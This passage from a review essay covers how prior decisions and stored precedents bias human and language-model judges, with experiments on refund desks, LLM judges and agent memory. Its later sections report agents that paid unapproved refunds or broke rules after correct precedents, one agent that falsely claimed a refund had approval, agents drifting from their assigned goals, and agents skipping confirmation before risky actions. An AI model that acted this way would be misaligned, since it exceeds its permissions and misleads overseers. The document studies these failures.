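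In the experiment closest to building a repository, Levari and colleagues asked participants to act as members of an ethics board and judge mock proposals for scientific studies. According to Scientific American, the team prepared hundreds of proposals, and independent raters checked that they ranged from ethical to unethical. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants started to judge innocuous ones unethical. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. It occurred even when they warned participants about it, or instructed and paid them to resist it.

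A repository that works well could create these conditions for its curators. Suppose requests to a chatbot are spread evenly on a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 100, and a curator labels as serious the worst fifth of the requests she sees, which at first are those above 80. The system learns to refuse those requests without sending them to her, so she now sees only requests from 0 to 80. The worst fifth of these starts at 64. Once the system refuses those too, her threshold falls to about 51.

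This example exaggerates the effect, because a real curator would not reset her standard completely each time, but it shows why the change could be hard to notice. She labels 20% of requests as serious in every round, so her statistics look steady while the repository becomes much stricter. The early and late labels also look the same in the file, so a system that retrieves them will treat "serious" as having one meaning.

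This kind of drift also weakens the usual check of stored labels against fresh judgment. If the person with authority over the repository has been reading the same queue, her judgment may have shifted along with the labels, so the two will agree. A maintainer can test for this by putting some early cases back into the queue and comparing the new labels with the old ones. Putting old serious cases back might also slow the shift by making such cases less rare, though she may recognise them and repeat her earlier answer.

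Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that changing a standard sometimes makes perfect sense, as when an emergency room doctor on a quiet night attends promptly to injuries that would have to wait on a busy one. A content policy is different, because the harm a request could do doesn't depend on how many worse requests arrived that week. A moving threshold would be fine if curators were deciding which requests deserve scarce human attention, but it causes trouble when they store the result as a precedent about what is allowed.

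In a Harvard release carried by Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert suggested that institutions may need mechanisms to guard against the effect, since awareness is not enough, but he said no one yet knew what would prevent it. Lukas Röseler has nominated the experiments for independent replication in *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on the website of FORRT, an open-science group. He regards the phenomenon as robust but thinks new laboratory data could corroborate it.

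### When the next decision goes the other way

*Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) examined real decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three settings, a decision in one direction made the opposite decision more likely next, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the cases. The bias was slight, according to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research on the PBS website.

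Chen and colleagues think the gambler's fallacy explains most of this pattern. People underestimate how often streaks happen by chance, so they expect tails after several heads. Similarly, an asylum judge who has granted three claims in a row may feel that the fourth is unlikely to be deserving too, and look harder for reasons to refuse it.

This tendency affects a repository differently from the way a pull towards consistency does. Suppose a curator decides 100 borderline requests and would approve half of them if each decision were independent. The percentages below are invented. The last column shows the standard deviation of the number of approvals, a measure of how far it would typically be from 50.

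| Tendency | Chance of approval after an approval | Chance of approval after a denial | Typical distance from 50 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| Alternation | 48% | 52% | 4.8 |
| Consistency | 60% | 40% | 6.1 |

A tendency towards consistency produces runs of similar decisions, so some repositories end up noticeably more lenient than others. A tendency to alternate slightly reduces that variation. It mainly harms individuals, since somebody with a good claim may lose because the previous person won.

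Chen and colleagues report in a working-paper version that the reversals were stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced decision-makers, and when incentives for accuracy were weaker. They were also stronger when successive cases were similar or close together in time. A repository curator who works through a batch of near-identical variations would meet both conditions. Two cases that differ only in an unimportant detail might then receive opposite labels, and a model could wrongly treat the detail as important.

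The finding about similar cases counts against the idea that people seek consistency when two cases look alike and alternate when they don't. Chen and colleagues also could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong claim makes the next one look weaker, much as the lottery may have made the killing of the apprentice look worse. Anyone running a repository would do better to measure the direction of an order effect than to guess it, for example by giving the same batch of cases to several curators in different orders.

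### One person, one sitting

Most of these experiments lasted a single short session. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, participants who were not told to reflect spent a median of 49 seconds on their first trolley case. The researchers also chose dramatic cases that tend to produce contrasting reactions, so the effects may be smaller for ordinary refund requests. The asylum and loan decisions were real, but they show how one decision affects the next, not how a collection of decisions develops over years.

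The people in the order experiments also had no repository to consult. Troop and Lagnado distinguish a person's wish to be consistent with her own judgments from a court's duty to follow other judges' decisions. A written record could make early verdicts more influential, because they are not forgotten, and the latest case less influential, because it is seen alongside many others.

Panels might do better than individuals, since one member may notice what another overlooks. Troop and Lagnado had 85 students discuss the apprentice case in groups of up to six, while 29 others judged it alone. In both conditions, 72% of individual verdicts were guilty. But each group considered only one case, so the comparison does not show whether discussion reduces order effects.

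Most students gave the same verdict individually as their group had, including 57 of 64 in the groups that voted guilty and 17 of 21 in the groups that voted to acquit. Troop and Lagnado could not tell whether discussion had persuaded them or whether they wanted to appear consistent with the group. Either way, a panel's first verdict could give all its members the same starting point for the next case. Six people who judge separately and in different orders may also make mistakes, but their mistakes may differ.

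## Experiments with language models shown past cases

Judging one case may change how a person judges the next. Researchers can test for a similar effect in a language model because, unlike a person, it can decide the same case again with no memory of having judged before. Yao and colleagues kept a request and its policy fixed and changed only the past cases shown to the model alongside them.

### One refund request and three past cases

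For example, the researcher who wrote the cases made three near-copies of the Steam refund request from the first section, in which the customer had played for three hours and the online co-op mode was missing. Each copy keeps the complaint about the missing mode. In one, the customer wants a refund for in-game currency. In another, she has been banned for cheating in the game. In the third, she bought the game 200 days ago and has played it for 120 hours. The researcher judged that all three requests should be denied.

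A second set of three near-copies differed from the request only in playing time, which ranged from 40 minutes to an hour and a half. These customers were within the policy's two-hour limit, so they should get refunds. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese language model, decided the original request six times in each condition.

| Past cases shown with the request | Approvals out of 6 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
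| Three deniable cases, labelled DENY | 0 |
| The same three cases, labelled APPROVE | 6 |
| The same three cases, no labels | 0 |
| Three approvable cases, no labels | 0 |

Changing three lines of text raised the model's approvals from zero to six. In one of the six, the model wrote that the missing mode was a valid ground for a refund "as in similar past cases". But the policy in the same prompt rules out refunds for in-game purchases of this kind and for players banned for cheating, so two of the three past approvals the model relied on were wrong.

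### How far the labels move a decision

The full study used 65 requests under nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. Another 34 requests fell under the policies of six invented shops and insurers. All were close calls for DeepSeek, which had approved each request between one and three times out of four when shown no past cases.

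Each request had two sets of near-copies, one approvable and one deniable. For the public policies, the models were shown each set with APPROVE labels, with DENY labels, and with no labels. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models approved requests when the labels read APPROVE rather than DENY, averaged over the two sets.

| Model | Six invented policies | Nine public policies |
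|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 31.2 | 32.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 30.9 | Not tested |

The smallest of these effects has the widest 95% interval relative to its size, from 16.9 to 45.7 points, but even an effect of 16.9 points would matter to a customer. The average effect was positive for every model under every policy it was tested on.

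The large effect of labels was not obvious beforehand. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which random labels on worked examples often made little difference to a model's accuracy, and another in which larger models could follow labels the researchers had switched.

DeepSeek's behaviour determined which requests counted as close calls, so many of them were not close for the other models. When Luna saw no past cases, it gave the same answer all six times to each of 45 of the 65 public-policy requests. Switching the labels still changed its approval rate on those 45 by 27.2 points, compared with 45.0 points on the other 20. Even if a model answers a request the same way in repeated tests, a maintainer therefore can't assume that precedents won't change the answer.

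The format of the past cases made little difference in DeepSeek, where the effect was between 40.8 and 46.3 points whether they appeared in a user's message, in one of the model's own turns or as the result of a lookup. Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points, but it also lowered the approval rate without past cases from 54.4% to 25.0%, which may explain part of the reduction.

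The model may sometimes have confused the request with a past case and decided the wrong one. In 48 of DeepSeek's 2,340 public-policy decisions with past cases, the reason it gave contained details found only in those cases. The main findings held without these decisions.

### Approvable cases make approval less likely

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect to their labels. Without labels, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 points less often when shown approvable cases than when shown deniable ones, and Luna approved them 21.0 points less often. DeepSeek's approval rates on the public policies show both effects.

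| Three past cases shown | Labelled APPROVE | No labels | Labelled DENY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvable facts | 44.1% | 33.1% | 5.6% |
| Deniable facts | 73.6% | 59.2% | 28.7% |

Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of cases. Correct precedents of either kind lowered this rate, to 44.1% when they were approvable cases labelled APPROVE and to 28.7% when they were deniable cases labelled DENY.

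Unlabelled approvable cases lowered the rate from 55.1% to 33.1%, and adding their APPROVE labels reversed only half of that drop. Unlabelled deniable cases left the rate at 59.2%, close to where it started, and adding their DENY labels then lowered it by 30.5 points. For both sets of facts, adding DENY labels moved the rate at least twice as far as adding APPROVE labels.

A maintainer who finds the refund desk too strict might add more approved cases to its file. According to these figures, replacing denied cases with approved ones would help, but the desk would still approve fewer doubtful requests than with an empty file. In this experiment, though, all three cases had the same outcome, and a real search will often return a mixture.

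The lookup itself might have made the model more cautious, so Yao and colleagues also tested a lookup that returned no cases. With this empty lookup, DeepSeek approved 53.6% of requests, compared with 55.6% in the same run without a lookup, a difference well within what chance could produce. Compared with the empty lookup, unlabelled approvable cases lowered approval by 22.3 points. Deniable cases raised it by 6.7 points, though that increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the effect therefore comes from approvable cases making the request look worse.

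### Why good cases might hurt a request

Yao and colleagues consider two explanations. The first, which they call discriminative inference, is that the model uses the past cases to infer what the current request lacks. If three past customers all played for less than two hours, the current customer's three hours stand out as the difference. This can be a sensible way to read precedents. The second is a contrast bias, in which strong cases raise the standard for the next request, whether or not they reveal a flaw in it.

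People show something similar. In Troop and Lagnado's lifeboat experiments, participants judged the killing of the apprentice more harshly after considering a fairer way to choose a victim. Yao and colleagues also mention an experiment with language models by Nuo Chen and others, in which the models gave documents lower relevance scores after highly relevant ones.

Approvable facts lowered DeepSeek's approval about as much on requests that people would approve as on requests they would deny. Three annotators judged 40 of the public-policy requests from the written policy alone and agreed on an answer for 39. Approval fell by 24.6 points on the 19 requests they would approve and by 23.3 points on the 20 they would deny. If approvable cases were helping the model notice flaws that justify denial, which would be more reassuring, approval should have fallen mainly on the requests that the annotators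 would deny.

On requests that deserved approval, the approvable cases clearly moved the model away from the human answer, so the effect isn't only a correction. Some correction may still be mixed in, and with so few requests, the difference between the two groups is uncertain by about 25 points in either direction.

The annotation does not show whether inference or contrast is responsible. A model that infers what a request lacks could still give the missing feature too much weight and so turn down good requests too. A better test would use past cases approved under a rule unrelated to the request's weakness. For example, if a customer's only problem is that she returned an item late, three approvals for customers who received the wrong item give the model little information about lateness. Those approvals should lower her chances if the model has a contrast bias, but not if it relies on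 discriminative inference.

The existing data come close to this test but can't replace it. Yao and colleagues paired requests with past cases written for other requests, but for 52 of the 65 requests, every borrowed approvable case relied on a rule that could also have justified approving the request itself.

The answer would affect whether maintainers should store the rule behind each approval. If the model is inferring what a request lacks, the rule might help it check whether the missing feature was decisive. If strong cases simply raise the model's threshold for approval, storing the rule might make no difference.

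### Less similar cases and clearer requests

A further DeepSeek run measured how much of the label effect depends on near-copies. Each request appeared with its own near-copies and, separately, with near-copies borrowed from another request under the same policy.

| Change to the past cases | Request's own near-copies | Another request's near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE labels instead of DENY | +42.7 points | +9.0 points |
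| Approvable facts instead of deniable, no labels | −29.0 points | −22.3 points |

The label effect shrank by about four fifths, and its interval now reached zero. The facts effect shrank by less than a quarter, which could be due to chance. The two sets of cases differed in the rules they relied on as well as in their similarity to the request, so similarity alone may not explain these changes.

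On this evidence, a wrong label does most harm when the next request is almost the same as the stored one. Feng and colleagues' recipe would produce many such pairs, because it fills a repository with families of cases that differ in one dimension. Those families help show which features matter, but labels are also likely to have the most influence within them. In a sparse repository, labels would have less influence, but the facts of the retrieved cases could still lower approval.

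Yao and colleagues also tested 72 public-policy cases from outside their selection, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. Switching the labels changed approval by 4.0 points, just short of the study's standard for a finding. But these cases appeared only with borrowed precedents, which have little effect even on close cases. Nobody has yet tested DeepSeek on requests it finds clear, using near-copies of those requests as precedents.

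Precedents may help when a question has a definite answer. In 24 invented cases that needed one step of arithmetic, such as counting days across the end of a month, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time with no precedents. It was right 93.8% of the time when shown three correctly labelled precedents, and 81.2% when the labels were reversed. The gap between correct and reversed labels is uncertain, but there was no sign that reversed labels made the model less accurate than it was with no precedents.

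### A run of earlier verdicts

A model can also see past verdicts when earlier items remain in its conversation. Companies often have a model judge many items in one conversation because this is cheaper than starting a new one for each item. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), short for "accumulated message effects on LLM judgments", tested how the earlier verdicts affect the next one.

Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each model judged an item alone and then after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items. The earlier answers were about 90% "yes" in some conversations, about 90% "no" in others, and evenly split in a third group. The model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons. Some of those changes would have happened by chance, since each comparison used ten tries per condition.

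The direction of the shift is harder to establish, because the paper's description conflicts with its scores. Temkit describes a pull towards the prevailing answer and an overall drift towards "no". But it defines the score for a mostly-"no" history as the increase in the probability of "no", and the average score was −0.113, meaning "no" became less likely. By the same formula, "no" also became less likely after a balanced history and "yes" became more likely after a mostly-"yes" one, so all three histories would have pushed the models towards "yes".

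The examples fit the formula better than they fit the description. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a comment calling an idea the dumbest its writer had ever heard in ten out of ten trials. After a run of mostly "no" answers, it approved the same comment ten times out of ten. Until someone uses the published data to resolve the discrepancy between the formula and the description, the study is good evidence that earlier verdicts can change later ones, but not that models copy them.

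Other findings do not depend on the direction. The average score was 0.135 away from zero on items where a model was most uncertain when it judged them alone, and 0.041 away on items where it always gave the same answer. People also most want a judge's help with uncertain items. Longer histories did not have a larger effect, at least between 5 and 50 earlier items.

Temkit also concludes that position in the conversation doesn't matter, because average scores were similar (−0.36 to −0.39) whether five "no"-leaning turns came at the start, came at the end, or were spread through 50 turns. This is weak evidence. In the same two models on the same task, 50 balanced turns produced scores of −0.30 and −0.45, so the five slanted turns may have added nothing. Fifty general-knowledge questions had a much smaller effect, so earlier turns seem to matter mainly when they contain judgments.

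One experiment compared two orders of the same 21 items, with the model's own answers left in the conversation. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the fourteenth item. This rise is weak evidence that earlier answers influenced later ones, since "no" was the right answer for the later items. Compared with judging each item alone, the sorted order produced almost no average shift, while an order mixing good and bad items produced a significant one. Temkit still recommends mixing if items must share a conversation, because the mixed order showed no trend from beginning to end.

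In a smaller test by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek decided three easy cases before the real request. It approved the request 9.4 percentage points less often when the easy cases should be approved than when they should be denied. The difference was in the same direction as the facts effect but was not statistically significant.

Temkit's main advice is to judge each item in its own new conversation. A repository can only partly follow this advice, because a new conversation removes the previous customers in the queue but must still include the retrieved cases, which are there to guide the decision.

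### An earlier score for the same item

A maintainer who reviews stored cases will usually see each case with its existing label. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar situation, in which a model judges something that already has a score. Anchoring is the psychological term for the influence of an initial number on a later judgment.

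Eight models, mostly older than those in the refund study, scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The previous score was a random number below 4, but nothing in the models' input indicated this.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 and its pass rate by 22.3 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 and its pass rate by 14.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, hardly changed.

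The size of the earlier score seemed to matter less than its presence. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and to 4.36 when the prompt included an earlier score. The model's probabilities for each score were nearly the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that their prompt added the attempt number along with the score, so they can't attribute the whole effect to the score.

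Their second experiment is closer to checking a repository. It used 441 samples from a company that handles messaging campaigns, with human labels in three categories from compliant to prohibited. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it judged them without the old label, and 11.3% when the prompt included it. On the 219 samples that the classifier had got right, showing GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

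A wrong label in a repository may therefore survive review simply because the reviewing model is shown it. Yao and colleagues also tested a safeguard that hides the label and has the model decide the case again from the facts.

Telling the model to ignore the earlier judgment had mixed results. With this instruction, GPT-4.1 was as accurate on the 219 messaging samples with the wrong label as without it. But the instruction did not reduce the drop in the score that GPT-4.1 gave a summary on a scale from 0 to 5. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased that drop from 0.43 to 0.63.

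### When new decisions go back into the store

In the main refund experiments, the researchers chose the past cases, and the model's answers never became precedents for other requests. Yao and colleagues say that precedents retrieved naturally in a stream of requests still need study.

A rough calculation suggests what such a stream might do. Averaged over the two sets of facts, DeepSeek approved 58.9% of public-policy requests next to three APPROVE labels and 17.2% next to three DENY labels. Suppose a long series of similar doubtful requests arrives, and the three retrieved cases always carry the label of the latest decision. The long-run share of approvals, s, then satisfies

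s = 0.589s + 0.172(1 − s)

which gives about 29%, well below the 55.1% that DeepSeek approved without past cases. The repository would become stricter than the same model judging each request afresh, without anyone entering a wrong label on purpose.

The order of the first few requests would matter much less in this calculation than in the earlier nearest-case example, where the effect of an initial approval never faded. Here that effect shrinks to 42% of its size with each further decision, and to about 1% after five. But the calculation is crude, because real searches return mixed labels and may reach far back into the file, and stored close calls would not have the clear-cut facts of the cases in the experiment.

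An experiment could settle this by giving a model the same requests in several orders, storing each decision, and comparing the resulting files. A brief search found no study that does this with a repository of decided cases. The closest work is on the memories that AI agents keep of earlier conversations and tasks.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, built a memory twice from the same records, once in the original order and once in reverse. One of their systems grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. In their example, a user describes the joy of making a budget with friends and later mentions other financial activities. In the original order, the later record replaces the one about the budget, so the assistant can no longer answer a question about it. In reverse order, the budget record arrives last and is kept.

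Across 63 questions about 29 users, the two memories had almost no records in common, and accuracy was 44 percentage points higher with the reversed one. The grouping was fairly stable, and nearly all the change came from which member of each group was kept.

Xu and colleagues then checked whether the lost records were responsible. When a record that supported the right answer was missing, the model answered 21% of questions correctly. Putting the record back raised this to 88%, while adding an irrelevant record of the same length raised it only to 28%.

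A second system kept only the three most recent records. Reversing the order also changed many of its answers, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so a maintainer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed the effect.

These experiments test recall, and the stored records are not verdicts. But a similar choice arises when a repository merges near-duplicate cases, as the early program PROTOS could. If two near-identical requests received opposite labels and the system keeps only one of them, the order of arrival can determine which label guides later requests.

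Agents that store experience from tasks are also sensitive to order. In a preliminary test in *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reordering the same tasks changed which agents performed best. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) reports accuracy of 38.0% on a simulated household benchmark when similar tasks were grouped together and 42.4% when the order was shuffled. Without memory, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point on five of the six benchmarks tested.

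The mix of experience also matters. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues had agents retry a coding problem after a series of other problems. An agent that retrieved its most similar past attempts scored an average of 11.5 points lower than before when most of the other problems were helpful, and 18.1 points lower when most were misleading.

Coding problems come with tests that show when a remembered solution has made the agent worse, though such checks can fail. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites work by Ye and colleagues in which an agent formed false memories because the program grading its attempts made errors. A discretionary refund has no such automatic test, so a bad precedent could keep guiding decisions until a person reviewed the case.

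## Experiments with models that follow their own earlier decisions

A bad precedent can keep guiding decisions until somebody reviews it, but good precedents can cause errors too. In the queues that Tian and colleagues built, deciding every earlier item correctly could make an agent more likely to break a rule later.

### One correct decision in a queue

The agent in these experiments is a small language model that runs on a user's device. A more capable model in the cloud sends it requests, and the small model decides whether to carry out each one, skip it or ask the user. It is often the last check before an irreversible action, such as a refund or a deletion.

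As in the legal-hold example from the first section, each test compares two queues that differ only in the third request. Suppose the agent may approve refunds of up to $200 by itself. In one queue, the third request is for an ordinary refund. In the other, it is the cleared item, a $2,150 refund that the agent may pay because a manager has approved it. The seventh request in both queues is the restricted item, a $2,400 refund that no manager has approved. A third set of queues concerned software packages that other code still needed.

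Tian and colleagues tested 13 models from nine developers. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and small enough to run on a single graphics card. The safe rate is the percentage of runs in which the agent did not act on the restricted item. In all 13 models, this rate was lower after a cleared item than after an ordinary one, by between 0.3 and 47.5 percentage points. The table shows six of the models.

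| Model | Safe rate after an ordinary item | Safe rate after a cleared item | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 94.5% | 47.1% | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0% | 69.8% | 29.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.6% | 67.2% | 10.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0% | 96.2% | 3.8 (not clear, p = 0.058) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 1.1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3 (not clear, p = 0.12) |

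Only the falls for Gemma-4-E4B and Seed-OSS-36B were not statistically clear, and the Seed-OSS-36B result is based on four violations in 1,536 runs. Repeat runs supported both falls (p < 0.05), but the one for Seed-OSS-36B was still only about 0.2 points.

Developers can adjust how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Tian and colleagues report each model at the setting where the effect was largest, so these figures show the models near their worst. At the one setting that all the models shared, eight still showed a clear fall, but Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B committed no violations in either queue. The claim about all 13 models is therefore weaker than it sounds, though the effect in the most affected models is not in doubt.

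In those tests, the agents answered without reasoning first, and nobody had told them the rule. To address both limitations, Tian and colleagues ran four of the models on an existing customer-service benchmark with reasoning switched on, and added a rule against lifting a line's suspension after its contract had ended. Nemotron-3.5 broke that rule in 5% of runs after making a permitted change of another kind, and in 62% after correctly lifting a similar suspension. The other three models also broke it more often after lifting a similar suspension, by between 2 and 17 percentage points.

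### What the agent carries forward

The cleared item might have increased violations simply by mentioning large refunds or legal holds. To test whether the agent's own decision mattered, Tian and colleagues edited its history, keeping the cleared item and its approval but replacing the agent's action with a skip or a question to the user. They then had the agent decide the restricted item again.

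In the main version of this test, all seven models shifted their later action towards the substituted one. An agent that appeared to have skipped the cleared item was more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item changed the rate of skipping only about a fifth as much, so the agents were not just repeating their last action. This resembles the label effect that Yao and colleagues found at the refund desk.

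Similarity also mattered in other tests. In some models, a correct exception to a different rule raised violations less than half as much as the cleared item did, or lowered them. One cleared item raised violations in all seven models that Tian and colleagues tested on queues of two, and three more cleared items added little. The effect persisted when several ordinary items came in between.

Writing each item's status beside it, for example that nobody had approved the refund, removed at least 0.87 of the effect in every model tested. Where Tian and colleagues compared the two, this worked better than restating the rule. The agents therefore seem to remember the rule but have trouble applying it to a particular item. But a status field also gives the agent the answer, so this result shows where the failure occurs more than how to prevent it. A discretionary refund has no such field, because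 the agent must decide whether the customer should get the money.

On Horty's reason model, the cleared refund would not have this influence. The reason for paying it was the manager's approval, which the restricted refund lacks, so the earlier decision leaves the agent free to refuse. If the recorded reason had been only that the customer received a faulty product, the precedent could have required the agent to pay the second customer if they had received one too. The affected agents behaved somewhat as if they had recorded a broad reason like this.

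### Why an audit finds no faulty step

Suppose an auditor reads the refund queue to find out why the agent paid $2,400 without approval. She can tell from the payment's record that it was a violation, but no earlier mistake led to it. The agent was right to pay the $2,150, so removing that decision from the history as a bad precedent would discard a correct decision.

The agent's own account may mislead her further. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B reported at the end that both large refunds had manager approval, although only the first did. When the third request had been an ordinary refund, the same model noticed that the $2,400 request lacked approval and asked what to do. Tian and colleagues also had agents write a one-word verdict before acting. Most of the models they asked wrote that the restricted item was allowed, so these models apparently didn't know they were breaking the rule.

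A repository that checks each label before storing it would rightly admit the $2,150 decision. Such a check can stop wrong decisions from spreading, but it can't detect that a correct one will mislead the next reader. To detect that, a maintainer would have to test later decisions with and without the precedent. Tian and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating agents over whole sessions. They also retrained affected models with a method called Paired Decision Distillation.

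### When the record and the instructions disagree

An agent's history can also conflict with the goal its instructions give it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of a fictional investment fund in a simulated market. They counted a model as drifting if it invested less in stocks that suited its assigned goal than it did without interference, or if it failed to sell stocks that no longer suited that goal.

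In some runs, the agent received news stories and emails urging it towards a different goal, so any drift there reflects other people's arguments as well as its own record. In a second setting, which better isolates the effect of the record, the agent first pursued profit, as instructed, and then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading for profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, including those that combined the switch with outside pressure, though it sometimes left a small share of the old ones unsold.

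Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. They replaced those actions with random strings and found that drift grew with the number of strings in the history. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant, yet they also describe pattern-matching as the primary mechanism. Their caution seems more justified, because an agent that copies random strings cannot operate its trading tools and so gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal. They also advise against using their tests to compare future models, because the environment is too simple.

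Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer models did better in the same environment. Models released in 2025 held to the profit goal almost perfectly through 30 rounds of pressure. They did worse when they inherited the decisions of GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from it. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a harder test, where the inherited record included a long temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

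Replacing a weak model with a better one still leaves the weak model's decisions in the repository. The experiment doesn't show how common this problem would be, because the inherited history in the main test came from a single run of GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues also tested a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the environment.

In another test, which resembles a change of policy, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to say that it should minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly switched when it could reason first. The researchers did not tell the models that the instructions had changed, whereas a sensible maintainer would. Still, a store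 that changes its refund policy but keeps its old cases would create a similar conflict.

### When past outputs become memory

So far, the earlier decisions were part of the conversation or task that the agent was continuing. Some agents also save completed tasks and retrieve similar ones later, which is closer to a precedent repository. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three of them, mostly running on GPT-4o mini:

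- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. It had 2,392 tasks and retrieved four past examples for each.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It had 2,000 tasks and retrieved one example for each.
- The third agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. It had 1,200 tasks and retrieved three examples for each.

Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored examples. Xiong and colleagues then varied which of the agent's own outputs went into its memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

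| Outputs added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those that an automatic check passed | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference for network attacks was negligible. Having a language model check the memories nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records, where the model judged only whether the task was finished, but the driving agent did worse than it did with no new memories.

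Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following, meaning that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. Part of their evidence is a plot of average task similarity against average output similarity as the memory grows. Two running averages can easily rise together, so this plot alone does not prove that the agent was copying.

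A substitution test by Xiong and colleagues gives better evidence. They let the driving agent retrieve the same past situations but replaced its stored paths with the correct ones, and it immediately drove better. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened over time, as one would expect if errors in old outputs were causing errors in new ones that then went into memory. The gap also widened with the automatic check, but it gradually closed when the agent stored only paths close to the correct one.

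That strict filter stands in for a human reviewer, but it compares each output with a known answer, and discretionary refunds have no such answer. Xiong and colleagues also tested ways of pruning stored memories.

In another experiment, they grouped similar tasks together and presented one group after another, with the strict filter in place. Performance usually stayed close to what it was with the original order. This is mildly reassuring, but a steady average can hide changes in individual answers, as it did in one of the memory systems that Xu and colleagues tested.

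### Memories of harmless work

An agent can learn the wrong thing even when it has completed every task in its record. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents accumulate memories from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing household chores in a simulator. They then gave the agents harmful instructions and measured how often the agents carried them out.

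The rate rose for all seven models on all three safety tests. On one test of web tasks, it went from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the other increases were only two or three points, but 21 increases out of 21 are unlikely to be due to chance. Replacing the memories with other text of the same length brought GPT-4o's rate back to 38%, so the longer prompts did not cause the increase. Retrieving more memories made the problem worse.

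Zhao and colleagues think the memories make agents more inclined to act, because they all show how to complete a task and never when to refuse one. This is a selection effect, like that of the refund desk that filed only its approvals. But in other cases, the memories only reminded the agent how to format its commands, which let it finish harmful tasks it had previously failed to complete. In the household test, this accounted for 39% of the cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed from safe to unsafe behaviour. When the memories also included refusals, agents carried out fewer harmful instructions but refused more harmless ones.

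In these experiments, the harm appeared early and then levelled off without going away, but harm can also appear late. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent whose safety stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly collapsed. A maintainer who checked only the first 50 decisions would have missed the collapse. The paper suggests that particular incidents in an agent's experience can trigger such a change.

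Agents may also save a lesson instead of the case it came from. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell an agent to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said.

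Liang and colleagues then loaded the notes into new sessions with much higher stakes, where the agent should have checked something before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without checking in less than 1% of runs without notes, and in 35% to 81% of runs with them, depending on model and kind of task. Both are much more capable than the models in Tian and colleagues' queues, so greater capability doesn't by itself solve the problem.

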